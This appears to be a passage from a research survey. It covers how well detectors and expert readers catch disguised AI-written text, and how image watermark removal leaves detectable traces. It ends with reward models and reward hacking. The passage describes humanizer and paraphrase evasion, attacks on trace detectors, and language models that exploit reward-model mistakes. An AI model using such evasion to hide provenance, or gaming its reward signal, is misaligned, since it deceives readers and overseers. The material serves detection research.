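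Rivera Soto and colleagues tested pooling on their own paraphraser. For each number of documents, the table gives the best detector's AUROC, restricted to false-positive rates of at most 1%, on blog posts written by newer language models.

| Blog posts pooled | Unaltered machine text | Rewritten in a person's style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
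| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Detection returned much more slowly for other kinds of text. With ten documents, the best detector reached only 0.68 on Reddit comments and 0.62 on Amazon reviews. The blog posts were longer, but that explains only part of the gap, since ten Reddit comments contain about as much text as five or six blog posts. In the main experiment, with older models, the paraphraser's Reddit comments stayed hard to detect up to about 50 documents, while a model trained only against Fast-DetectGPT became easy to detect at five.

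On Reddit, the detectors that use word probabilities recovered sooner than the style detector. The paraphraser had evidently imitated human style well, and more of the remaining signal was in how predictable the words were.

Pooling within a single long document can also work. In a test on 250 essays, the best detector's restricted AUROC after five paragraphs was 1.00 or 0.74, depending on how the researchers applied the paraphraser.

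An investigator can pool documents only after establishing that they come from one source, such as a reviewer's account or a student's coursework. The calculation also assumes that a machine wrote all of them. Mixing in human writing makes detection harder, and a teacher with only one short essay cannot use pooling. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained their paraphraser against a detector that judged one text at a time, so these curves don't show how well pooling would work against a paraphraser trained to evade it.

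## Experienced readers and disguised AI text

A person can also serve as the second detector. Readers notice things that word-probability scores don't measure, such as whether a quotation sounds like speech or whether an article has anything new to say. But most people can't tell even undisguised AI text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were AI-generated and were right 50–52% of the time. In another study it cites, training raised accuracy to only about 55%.

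Teaching experience does not help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones.

### Finding readers who can tell

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for people who are better at detecting AI text. They hired freelancers to read 300 English nonfiction articles averaging about 730 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers labelled each article as human or AI and explained their decisions.

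Five readers first judged 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of them did not use language models for writing. These four flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written but also 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, though they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, got 58 of the 60 right.

Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more people who edited or wrote professionally and often used language models. They gave the recruits five articles that at most two of the first five readers had judged correctly. Five got at least four right, and four of those five recruits later judged at least 54 of the 60 articles correctly. These four and the successful original reader became the "experts" who read the other 240 articles.

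The paper's title is therefore too broad. Six of the ten frequent users did not qualify for the panel, although the trial articles were unusually hard. The experts' scores on the first batch are also inflated because Russell and colleagues used that batch to choose the experts, but the later batches don't have this problem.

By majority vote, the five experts missed one of the 150 AI articles and flagged none of the 150 human ones. The panel may still wrongly flag some human articles, since even a panel that does so 2% of the time would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 150. Individually, the experts were less reliable, catching between 59% and 97% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging between 1% and 12% of the human ones.

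### Paraphrased and humanized articles

In one batch, GPT-4o paraphrased the AI articles sentence by sentence. In another, Russell and colleagues tried to make the articles look as if a person wrote them. They asked the experts which signs of AI writing to look for and instructed OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid those signs, so this evasion was designed with the human readers in mind. The version they settled on could fool Russell herself.

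The table gives the share of AI articles caught, with the share of human articles wrongly flagged in brackets. Each batch had 30 AI articles and 30 human articles, so one article changes a share by about three percentage points.

| Detector | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
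| Pangram | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 90% (7%) |
| GPTZero | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 77% (0%) | 47% (3%) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% (0%) | 57% (3%) | 87% (0%) | 23% (3%) |
| Binoculars | 100% (0%) | 60% (7%) | 73% (0%) | 7% (0%) |
| RADAR | 67% (0%) | 10% (3%) | 0% (3%) | 0% (3%) |

A version of Pangram trained on humanized text caught 97% of the humanized articles but wrongly flagged 10% of the human ones in that batch. Pangram and GPTZero gave the researchers free access to their detectors.

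One of the five experts missed all 30 humanized articles. This expert had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, but o1-pro used them too. The other four each caught at least 87% of the articles, so the failure doesn't show in the majority vote. They were less confident than before, though, and 15% of all judgements on this batch had the lowest confidence rating.

### What the experts noticed

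The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24%, quotations in 22% and clarity in 20%.

Rewording an article can defeat word-probability detectors such as Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, even if the article's construction stays the same. The experts noticed examples that always came in threes, vaguely optimistic endings, and quotes from specialists who all sounded like the article itself. These patterns depend little on particular words, so they can survive a paraphrase. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) similarly reports that commercial humanizing tools altered the surface of a text but had little effect on features of its content.

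Paraphrasing seems to have made AI vocabulary more obvious. The experts mentioned it in 88% of their explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for ordinary GPT-4o articles. GPT-4o also did the paraphrasing, so the second pass may have added more such words. Humanizing, by contrast, reduced the share of correct explanations for o1-pro's articles that mentioned vocabulary from 57% to 42%. But the humanized articles used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than human articles did, which may be a trace of the evasion.

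In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether content can reveal AI involvement, using language models as the readers. Some of their texts were stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. A detector of AI prose should pass these stories, because a person chose every word. Asked who had come up with the ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered AI for 98% of the stories, Claude Opus 5.5 for 64% and Gemini 4 Argon for 30%. Traces of AI evidently remained even when a person had written all the prose, but most of the models could not detect them reliably.

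### Commercial humanizers

Many websites sell humanizing tools, mainly to students. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), written by employees of Pangram Labs, which sells the Pangram detector, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers. The worst tools inserted invented citations, rows of question marks and meaningless phrases. When GPT-4o was asked which version was more fluent, it chose the rewritten text over the original 26% of the time for the best group of tools and 3% for the worst.

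The researchers then tested detectors on student essays, setting each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human essays. "Baseline" is their own detector, trained on ordinary AI text only. "Retrained" is the same detector after training that included a small amount of humanized text.

| Detector | AI essays caught | Humanized AI essays caught |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94% | 28% |
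| GPTZero | 100% | 60% |
| Baseline | 100% | 96% |
| Retrained | 100% | 98% |

The detector had most of its resistance to humanizers before retraining. Every humanizer was new to the baseline, so its 96% result is also the clearest evidence on unseen tools. Masrour and colleagues say the retrained detector also generalises to unseen tools, but they don't report separate results for those tools and the ones used in training.

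Retraining looks more valuable at the detectors' default thresholds, where it raised detection of humanized essays from 73% to 97%. But it also raised false positives from 0.3% to 3.4%, so some of the gain came from flagging text more readily.

Masrour and colleagues also trained a humanizer on examples that had evaded their detector. The detector still caught 93% of the new humanizer's output at its default threshold. This was a single round of training, and an evader who kept adapting might have done better.

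In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas, economists who declare no conflicts of interest, ran AI passages through one humanizer, StealthGPT. The detector Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. Originality missed about 5% of longer texts and up to 21% of shorter ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. In Pangram's own benchmark, its newer version had a 98.8% detection rate across 13 humanizers, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026).

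People may be able to catch much of what Pangram's detector misses. Pangram (2025) says its detector finds fluent humanized text more easily than clumsy text, and that most of the outputs it misses are garbled enough to spot easily by eye. Pangram also mentions a tortured phrase in a student essay, "Martin Luther Ruler, Jr." If Pangram is right, its detector and human readers tend to miss different texts. However, Pangram gives no figures for how often people catch the garbled ones.

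Humanizers can also change facts. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked the output of 11 commercial tools from October 2026. Depending on the tool, between 11% and 58% of the documents containing numbers or names had at least one changed or missing. The tools also reworded at least 11 of the 15 passages in quotation marks, six of which were statements by named people. A reader who looks up a quotation might discover the change, but a detector that only scores the wording would not. A false quotation is weak evidence of humanizing, though, because language models also invent quotations.

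In a separate test on text from US federal agencies, an open humanizer made AI text easier for some detectors to catch and harder for another. It raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.54, which is close to chance, to 0.65, and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.57 to 0.69. It lowered the AUROC of Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, from 0.94 to 0.86. Jev was still a much better detector than Binoculars, catching 57% of the humanized texts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 8%.

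### Imitated authors and newer models

Telling a model to imitate a particular author seems to hide AI text from commercial detectors better than a humanizer does, at least in scientific writing. In Epoch AI's test, three detectors missed 10–18% of imitations overall. The highest miss rate was 48%, for Pangram on scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro (16 of 33). With so few passages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Pangram missed only one of 99 imitations of fiction.

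Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI, as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. Pangram has since replaced the version that Epoch AI tested.

Epoch AI did not ask people to read the passages, and Russell and colleagues' experts read journalism by models from 2024, so neither study shows whether experienced readers would catch these imitations. More recent studies of ordinary readers are discouraging. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants gave AI-written and human-written news almost the same scores, and text from small open models was as hard for them to spot as GPT-4o's. People who said they were familiar with fake news did somewhat better. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), human raters were good at spotting AI-written survey answers, but the paper attributes this to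 respondents making little effort to hide them.

Trying to evade an AI detector may also help a text get past human readers. Tabach (2026, *Can Humans Detect AI?*) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned half of them that an AI detector would scan the result. Judges then compared pairs of pieces and chose the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time. The groups did not differ on measured features such as vocabulary and sentence structure. The statistical test treats the 1,999 comparisons as independent, although they all involve the same 21 writers, so one or two unusually human-sounding pieces could explain the result.

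### Dated cues and the cost of reading

Some of the experts' cues went out of date during the study. One expert noticed that AI articles often named people Emily or Sarah, and at least one of these names appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet articles. OpenAI then released o1-pro, which tended to use the names of real people. Another expert relied heavily on vocabulary and had used only ChatGPT. This expert caught 97% of the GPT-4o articles but 80% of Claude's, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch.

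Expert reading is also slow and expensive. The readers earned $2 an article and managed about ten an hour. If student papers were as short as these articles, having five readers check each of the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt submitted to Turnitin in 2022 would cost $750,000 and take about 37,500 hours in total. Tiredness could also reduce accuracy. In *Can Humans Tell?*, participants improved over the first 15 to 20 texts but got worse after about 30. Russell and colleagues recommend expert readers for high-stakes cases, where someone accused of using AI deserves an explanation.

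Language models can now provide such explanations much more cheaply. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o caught only one of the 30 humanized articles, even with a guide to the experts' cues. By late 2026, Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. The later paper's authors include all three from the 2025 study and Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs. Checking 1,000 texts cost $376 with Pangram and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate. Five human readers would cost $10,000 at the 2025 rate.

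These models do less well when a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or edited the prose. On a smaller sample of such texts, Gemini 4 Carbon recognised the prose as AI's 79% of the time. But some of the edits were very light. In one set of texts in the full collection, the median share of words changed was 2%.

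## Removing invisible watermarks from images

Images can also carry watermarks, made up of many pixel changes that are too small to see. The EU's AI Act lists watermarking as one way to identify AI content, and *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a watermark that Google has deployed at internet scale. Someone might remove the mark to pass off an AI image as a photograph, or another person's picture as their own.

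### How a decoder checks an image

An encoder adds the watermark, and a separate decoder checks for it. In the setup that *Made to Measure* (2026) describes, the decoder needs the secret key but not the original image. The operator also limits how often the decoder may detect the watermark in images that don't contain it.

Many watermarks hide a string of bits. The decoder reads a string from any image, even an unmarked one, and compares it with the expected string. An unmarked image should match about half of the bits by luck. If k of n bits match, the probability that an unmarked image would match at least as well is

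p = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. Evennou and Kijak (2026), in *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, count a watermark as present only if p is at most one in a million. With a 256-bit string, this takes 167 matching bits, or about 65%. Google's decoder can also decline to answer, which lets the operator limit both false alarms and missed watermarks.

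If a detector finds no watermark in an image, the image may never have had one, ordinary editing may have damaged it, or someone may have removed it on purpose.

### What counts as successful removal

Researchers who test removal methods usually check whether the decoder still finds the watermark and whether the picture still looks good. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, argue that these tests are insufficient because the evader wants the image to pass as ordinary, and a recognisable trace of removal will still attract suspicion. They add a third test, "forensic stealth", which requires that nobody can tell processed images from ordinary ones.

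Evennou and Kijak independently reached the same conclusion. They imagine a platform that checks each image for a watermark and, if it finds none, looks for traces that one was removed.

The same image has to pass all three tests. Suppose a method removed the watermark from half of its images and kept only the other half close to the original. It would score 50% on each of those two tests, but no image would pass both.

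### Six removal methods

Goonatilake and Ateniese tested six published methods. UnMarker changes the pixels directly. WatermarkAttacker and CtrlRegen+ use an image generator to redraw the picture. NFPA and Boundary Leakage alter the generator's internal representation of the picture, and Watermarks in the Sand makes many small random edits.

The researchers trained a separate trace detector for each watermark-removal method. For three of the methods, they started with about 158,000 photographs, artworks and AI images, left half unchanged and ran the other half through the remover. They then trained a standard image classifier to tell the two halves apart. They kept all versions of a picture in the same data split so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing pictures. The datasets for the other three methods were smaller because those methods were slow, worked only on images from one generator,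 or had no public code.

Most of the training images had never carried a watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese justify this by the kind of watermark they studied, which uses cryptography to make marked images look the same as unmarked ones to anyone without the key. A remover that doesn't know the key should then leave the same traces on both. This argument is weaker in practice, because other researchers have shown that about four million computing operations are enough to tell images with the practical version of this watermark from unmarked ones. But the test of all three conditions together used only images with real watermarks.

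The first two columns of figures in the table come from separate tests of various sizes, and the last two come from 150 watermarked images per method. The detection threshold is set to flag 1% of clean images.

| Removal method | Watermarks removed | Outputs caught by the trace detector | Images close to the source | Images passing all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 100% | 99.92% | 150 | 0 |
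| WatermarkAttacker | 1% | 99.82% | 150 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 67% | 99.95% | 150 | 0 |
| NFPA | 100% | 99.59% | 6 | 0 |
| Boundary Leakage | 31% (its inventors' figure) | 99.53% | not tested | not tested |
| Watermarks in the Sand | 100% | 99.09% | 64 | 1 |

Only one of the 750 images passed all three tests. It came from Watermarks in the Sand and may have passed by luck, since the detector for that method misses about 0.9% of its outputs, or one or two in 150. The other four methods had no successes in 150 images each, but their true success rates could still be as high as about 2%.

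The closeness test uses LPIPS, a neural network's measure of how different two images look, with a limit of 0.35 that Goonatilake and Ateniese chose for this study. NFPA fails mainly because of that limit, but a looser one would not have helped, because the trace detector caught all 150 of its images.

A single detector trained on all six methods did slightly worse, catching 97.6% of outputs at the target false-positive rate of 1% and 82.4% at 0.1%.

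### What the trace detectors recognise

WatermarkAttacker removed the watermark from only 2 of 186 images, but the detector for its traces caught nearly all of its outputs. The traces therefore come from the processing, whether or not the watermark survives. A platform wouldn't need the trace detector for most of these images, because the ordinary watermark check would still work. A flag from the trace detector also doesn't show that the image ever had a watermark.

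A detector could also succeed for trivial reasons, such as differences in file size. UnMarker's output files averaged 485 KB and the clean files 366 KB, and a classifier using only file size reached an AUROC of 0.765. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore resaved every image as an uncompressed bitmap, which made all the files the same size. The file-size classifier fell to 0.500, while the trace detector stayed at 0.9998. Stripping the metadata and saving all the images with identical settings made no difference to the trace detector either.

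Five of the six methods use an image generator, so their detectors might simply recognise any image that has passed through one. To test this, the researchers put harmless images through lighter versions of the same processing. At a score threshold of 0.5, the detectors flagged between 0.4% and 4.0% of them. This suggests that light processing rarely sets off the detectors, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would flag an image redrawn at full strength for an innocent reason.

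### JPEG compression

Websites often recompress uploaded pictures. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include part of UnMarker's trace, although Goonatilake and Ateniese did not establish this. The table shows how an earlier version of their UnMarker detector performed after they compressed both clean and processed images. Lower quality settings mean stronger compression.

| JPEG quality | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives |
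|---|---|---|---|
| Not compressed | 0.999 | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| 90 | 0.997 | 96.6% | 91.9% |
| 85 | 0.994 | 93.3% | 27.8% |
| 75 | 0.977 | 74.5% | 28.2% |

The AUROC hardly changed between quality 90 and 85, but detection at the strictest threshold fell by more than two-thirds. A series of steps meant to imitate a social media site lowered the AUROC for UnMarker more, to 0.766. The detectors for the other five methods stayed at 0.995 or above under the same steps, so this weakness seems specific to UnMarker's trace. Training a detector on images with the expected amount of compression might recover some of the loss, but the researchers didn't try this.

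### One detector for several methods

A platform rarely knows which removal method an evader has used. Evennou and Kijak therefore trained one detector on four methods. They took 5,000 photographs, added one of two watermarks (VideoSeal or TrustMark) to copies of each, and ran the copies through the four methods. The clean examples included watermarked images that nobody had attacked, so the detector couldn't treat the watermark as a sign of removal.

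The ranges in the table cover the two watermarks. The last column shows how well the detector recognised a method that was left out of its training data.

| Removal method | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives | AUROC when left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 67.5–68.8% | 25.3–25.4% | 0.767 |
| SANA-VAE | 86.5–89.9% | 34.2–40.3% | 0.868 |
| CtrlRegen | 86.5–88.8% | 36.9–42.7% | 0.985 |
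| WMForger | 99.8% | 80.1–81.5% | 0.988 |

These figures are much lower than Goonatilake and Ateniese's. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, only the WMForger result comes close to the high detection at very low false-positive rates that the paper's conclusion claims. If a platform used this threshold to screen a million ordinary images and 1,000 that had gone through DiffPure, it would catch about 250 of the DiffPure images and wrongly flag about 1,000 ordinary ones, so four out of five flags would be wrong. Evennou and Kijak suggest using the detector to pick out images for a second review, or to watch a small number of prominent accounts.

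Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained each of their main detectors to recognize only one removal method, with up to about 79,000 processed images for training and testing. Their images were 512 pixels on each side, while Evennou and Kijak shrank theirs to 224, which removes fine detail. The studies also tested different versions of CtrlRegen, which was detected 99.95% of the time in one study and under 89% in the other, both at a 1% false positive rate.

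The detector was less accurate on removal methods missing from its training data, with an average AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.998 for methods it had trained on. WMForger and CtrlRegen remained easy to recognise, probably because they change the image more. When DiffPure was left out of training, the detector caught only 13.3% of DiffPure's outputs, at a threshold that the paper doesn't specify.

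Evennou and Kijak think this matters less in practice, because methods with faint traces don't reliably remove the watermark. Their results support this for only one of the two watermarks. DiffPure removed 83% of the VideoSeal watermarks, the lowest rate of the four methods, but 98% of the TrustMark ones, slightly more than any other method.

DiffPure also left some of the VideoSeal signal intact. An average of 64% of the bits still matched, just below the 65% that the decoder required. If the operator accepted one false alarm in 1,000 rather than one in a million, the decoder would need only about 60%. It might then catch many of the images it had missed, perhaps more than the 25% that the trace detector caught at the same false-alarm rate.

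The researchers also ran their detector on 1,000 images from the image generator FLUX.1, and it flagged only one. They take this as evidence that the detector recognises watermark removal rather than AI-generated images in general. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because at the 0.1% threshold they used, the detector also missed about three-quarters of the outputs from their version of DiffPure, which is built on FLUX.1.

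### Learning from a hundred examples

Investigators may have only a few outputs from a given removal program. In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate detector for each of 23 kinds of processing, using just 100 processed images, 100 clean ones and 100 with an intact watermark. Each detector compares neighbouring regions of the image and measures the amount of fine detail at different scales, among other checks.

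The average detection rate at 1% false positives was between 82.75% and 88.17%, depending on image size and on whether the innocent images were clean or watermarked. With only 10 training images of each kind, the rate was 16 to 26 percentage points lower. Going from 100 to 200 images added at most 4.3 points. In one run, the detectors caught about 78% of NFPA outputs, compared with 99.6% for Goonatilake and Ateniese, who used about 25,000 processed images.

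The detectors also worked on five watermarks that were not in the training data, losing 0.4 to 7.8 points. They performed worst on redrawn images whose watermark the generator had built in from the start. For larger images of this kind, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.79, compared with 0.98 when the watermark had been added to a finished image.

The exact detection rates are uncertain because each test had only 100 innocent images, so one unusual image could move the threshold. Yang and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the test images themselves, which a platform could not do in advance.

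An investigator also has to know which detector to use. If each of the 23 detectors had a 1% false-positive rate and made mistakes independently, running them all would flag about 21% of innocent images.

### A study that found no obvious traces

By contrast, Guo, Kang and colleagues (2026) "did not find obvious consistent artifacts" in images after removing their watermarks, and in *Vanishing Watermarks* they call detecting removal an open problem. They had the image generator Stable Diffusion redraw 500 watermarked photographs and report that at most 24.5% of the hidden information survived under any of three watermarks. The redrawn pictures looked almost identical to the originals.

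The main reason for the disagreement is probably that they looked for traces differently. They considered whether the watermark decoders' output could reveal the removal, and found that nearly all the processed images would count as unwatermarked. They don't report training a classifier on examples of redrawn images, which is how the other three studies found their traces. A trained program can easily find signs that people can't see, as with the GPT-3 paraphrases that readers could barely distinguish from human text.

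Detection may also depend on how the watermark was removed. DiffPure, which works much like the redrawing in *Vanishing Watermarks*, was the hardest of the four methods for Evennou and Kijak's detector to catch. Goonatilake and Ateniese's detectors caught redrawn images almost every time, but only after training on tens of thousands of examples. Guo and colleagues were right that the traces are not obvious, but their not being obvious is not good evidence that none exist.

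### Evaders who know about the trace detector

None of the removal methods in these experiments was designed to avoid a trace detector. Evennou and Kijak expect that an evader who can query their detector could get past it, and they advise platforms to keep it private and limit access.

Goonatilake and Ateniese tested an evader with full access. They took 6,000 outputs from CtrlRegen+ and altered each one slightly to lower its score on the trace detector. Of the altered images, 99.97% scored below 0.5 and so evaded the detector. The researchers then trained a new detector on the altered images, and it separated them from clean images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The alterations hid the old trace from the first detector but added a new trace that another detector could learn.

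They repeated this three more times. In each round, the evader started again from the original 6,000 outputs and targeted the newest detector.

| Round | Detector targeted | Images that evaded it | AUROC of a newly trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 99.97% | 1.0000 |
| 2 | Retrained after round 1 | 0.35% | 1.0000 |
| 3 | Retrained after round 2 | 0.63% | 1.0000 |
| 4 | Retrained after round 3 | 1.38% | 0.9998 |

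The evader almost always failed in rounds 2 to 4. This is surprising, because it again had full access to the detector, and Carlini and Wagner's fully informed evader always beat their retrained detector. Goonatilake and Ateniese's evader always used the same search, with a limited number of steps and a cap on how much it could change the image, so a more inventive evader might have done better.

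The researchers also tested only one removal method, and they didn't check whether the watermark was still missing after the alterations. The results therefore show that fooling one fixed detector isn't enough to make an image look ordinary, but they don't show that retraining will always work.

In a second experiment, the researchers pursued all three goals at once by extending Watermarks in the Sand to favor edits that two of the evader's own trace detectors rated as ordinary. The search did not use the main trace detector. All 30 resulting images stayed close to their sources. The watermark was gone from 26 of them, but the main detector flagged all 26. The other four got past the main detector but still had their watermarks.

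Four of the 30 images got past a detector that the search didn't use. That detector normally misses fewer than 1% of this method's outputs, so the result suggests some transfer. But the images that looked most ordinary may have been those the search changed least. Goonatilake and Ateniese can't tell whether the search never produced a suitable image or the evader's detectors failed to recognise one.

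Four other attempts to make the outputs look more ordinary also failed. The best of four detectors still had an AUROC of 0.937 on the least detectable attempt. One attempt was meant to bring certain image statistics closer to those of clean images but moved them further away.

### Whether removal without a trace is possible

These failures don't show that every removal method must leave a trace. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, under strong assumptions, a method could remove the watermark, keep the image close to the source and leave no trace.

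The analysis divides an image into two parts. The content, s, is everything that has to stay the same, such as the objects in a photograph. The detail, c, is everything that can change without taking the image too far from the source. Among unwatermarked images, the content follows a distribution P, and the detail that goes with content s follows a distribution R_s. A watermark with key k leaves the content alone but gives the detail a different distribution, M_k,s.

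The remover keeps s and replaces c with new detail c′, chosen by a random rule T that doesn't depend on the key. The rule has to meet two conditions:

1. Every replacement it can produce stays within the permitted distance from the image it started with.
2. For every key, applying the rule to detail drawn from M_k,s gives new detail that follows exactly R_s.

Under these conditions, the content still follows P because neither the watermark nor the remover changes its distribution. The new detail follows R_s by the second condition. Together they therefore have the same distribution as in clean images, which makes the removal perfectly reliable in Böhme and Kirchner's sense. Even a detector with the secret key and unlimited computing power would flag the outputs only as often as it mistakenly flags clean images.

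A simple model shows that a watermark remover can keep an image close to its source and also make it statistically the same as a clean image. Suppose that every picture contains 100 tiny details, each with two possible states, and that in clean images each state is set as if by a fair coin toss. A watermark sets the 100 details to a secret pattern. The remover resets each detail by a coin toss, without needing to know the pattern. The result is statistically the same as a clean image, and it stays close to the source if changing these details never alters the picture too much.

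Real images are more complicated. The proof shows that the three goals are compatible, but its second condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because it requires a rule whose output already follows the distribution of clean images. Nobody knows how to build such a rule for Stable Diffusion or for any of the watermarks in the study. The rule would have to capture how the fine detail of ordinary images varies with their content, and produce new detail of the same kind while staying close to the source image.

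An approximate match would also help an evader. If the total variation distance between images with their watermarks removed and ordinary images (V in the limit on text detectors) is at most ε, then no detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than ε. For example, if ε is 0.05, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images can catch at most 6% of the images with watermarks removed. The trace detectors in the experiments caught 99%, so the removal methods they were trained on are very far from achieving an approximate match.

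An earlier paper, *Watermarks in the Sand*, proves that a sufficiently capable evader can remove any strong watermark while preserving the image's quality. The theorem does not address whether the resulting image would look ordinary.

### Ordinary editing

Whether a trace is suspicious depends on what people normally do to their pictures. Goonatilake and Ateniese point out that some routine edits can destroy a watermark of the kind they studied. A detector might recognise such an edit, but if many people make it before posting a picture, the trace doesn't show why someone made it.

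AI editing tools make it harder to tell watermark removal from harmless editing. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) argues that harmless edits with these tools already damage watermarks that were built to survive ordinary processing. If such edits become common, redrawn detail will be normal in online images, and a detector that flags it will lead to more false accusations. *RemTraceNet* would be especially prone to this problem because 12 of its 23 kinds of processing are conventional changes to an image's signal or shape, and its innocent images did not systematically include ones that a platform had recompressed.

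Yang and colleagues say that their detector cannot establish infringement or intent, and that investigators should weigh its result along with the original files, watermark keys and digital signatures. *Editing Away the Evidence* also describes a user who chooses an edit partly because they suspect it will weaken the watermark. Someone else may make the same edit with the same program only because they like how it looks, and no detector could tell the two images apart.

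## AI models trained against a reward model or a monitor

Developers often train language models on tasks that no program can grade, such as giving advice or summarising a post. People can say which of two answers is better, but they can't rate every answer a model produces during training. Developers therefore use a limited number of human comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

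They usually fit the scores r so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

An answer that scores one point more than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons.

A reward model is in effect a detector of bad answers, so training against it resembles training a model to fool a text detector. The score can rise because the answers improve or because they exploit the reward model's mistakes, and training reinforces both equally. Researchers call the exploitation reward hacking, or overoptimisation if the answers get worse while the score still rises. Unlike someone who sets out to fool a detector, the developer doesn't want this.

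### A rising score and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with GPT-3 models. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. Smaller reward models were trained on most of those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one, which they called the gold model. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

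They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised and original models, the gold score R follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early improvement and β the later decline. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

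Random mistakes alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true quality, or half a point if the two variances are equal. This fraction is never negative, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would not fall.

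Quality falls only if the reward model's mistakes get worse as the answers become less like those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it has stopped helping.

They also warn that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models they studied could not do. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that quality also rises and then falls when models are trained directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

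### How much a second reward model noticed

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the gains also appeared in other reward models' scores. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes. The five at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting values and the sample of web text they were trained on. The researchers then made five reward models from each language model, again changing only the seed. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary answers.

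One reward model then picked the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, and the others scored its choice. The table gives average scores for the largest size.

| Reward model that scores the choice | 1 summary to choose from | 8 summaries | 64 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that made the choice | 0.67 | 2.16 | 2.88 |
| Another with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| One with different pretraining | 0.67 | 1.81 | 2.35 |

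When a reward model chose from 64 summaries, its score rose by 2.21 points. Reward models with the same pretraining confirmed 89% of that gain, and those with different pretraining confirmed 76%. A second reward model therefore rejected at most about a quarter of the gain, and only about a tenth if it shared the first model's pretraining. The experiment doesn't show how much of the confirmed gain was a real improvement in the summaries.

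Pretraining probably matters because human comparisons give little information about how to score unusual answers. Reward models have to extrapolate from what they learned about language in pretraining, and those with the same pretraining tend to extrapolate in the same way.

Eisenstein and colleagues also averaged the scores of an ensemble of five reward models, and evaluated the results with a larger reward model. The table's first two rows show how often the larger model scored the selected answer higher than one from the original language model. The last two show the average score it gave to summaries after reinforcement learning with the weakest limit on how far the language model could change.

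| Test | One reward model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
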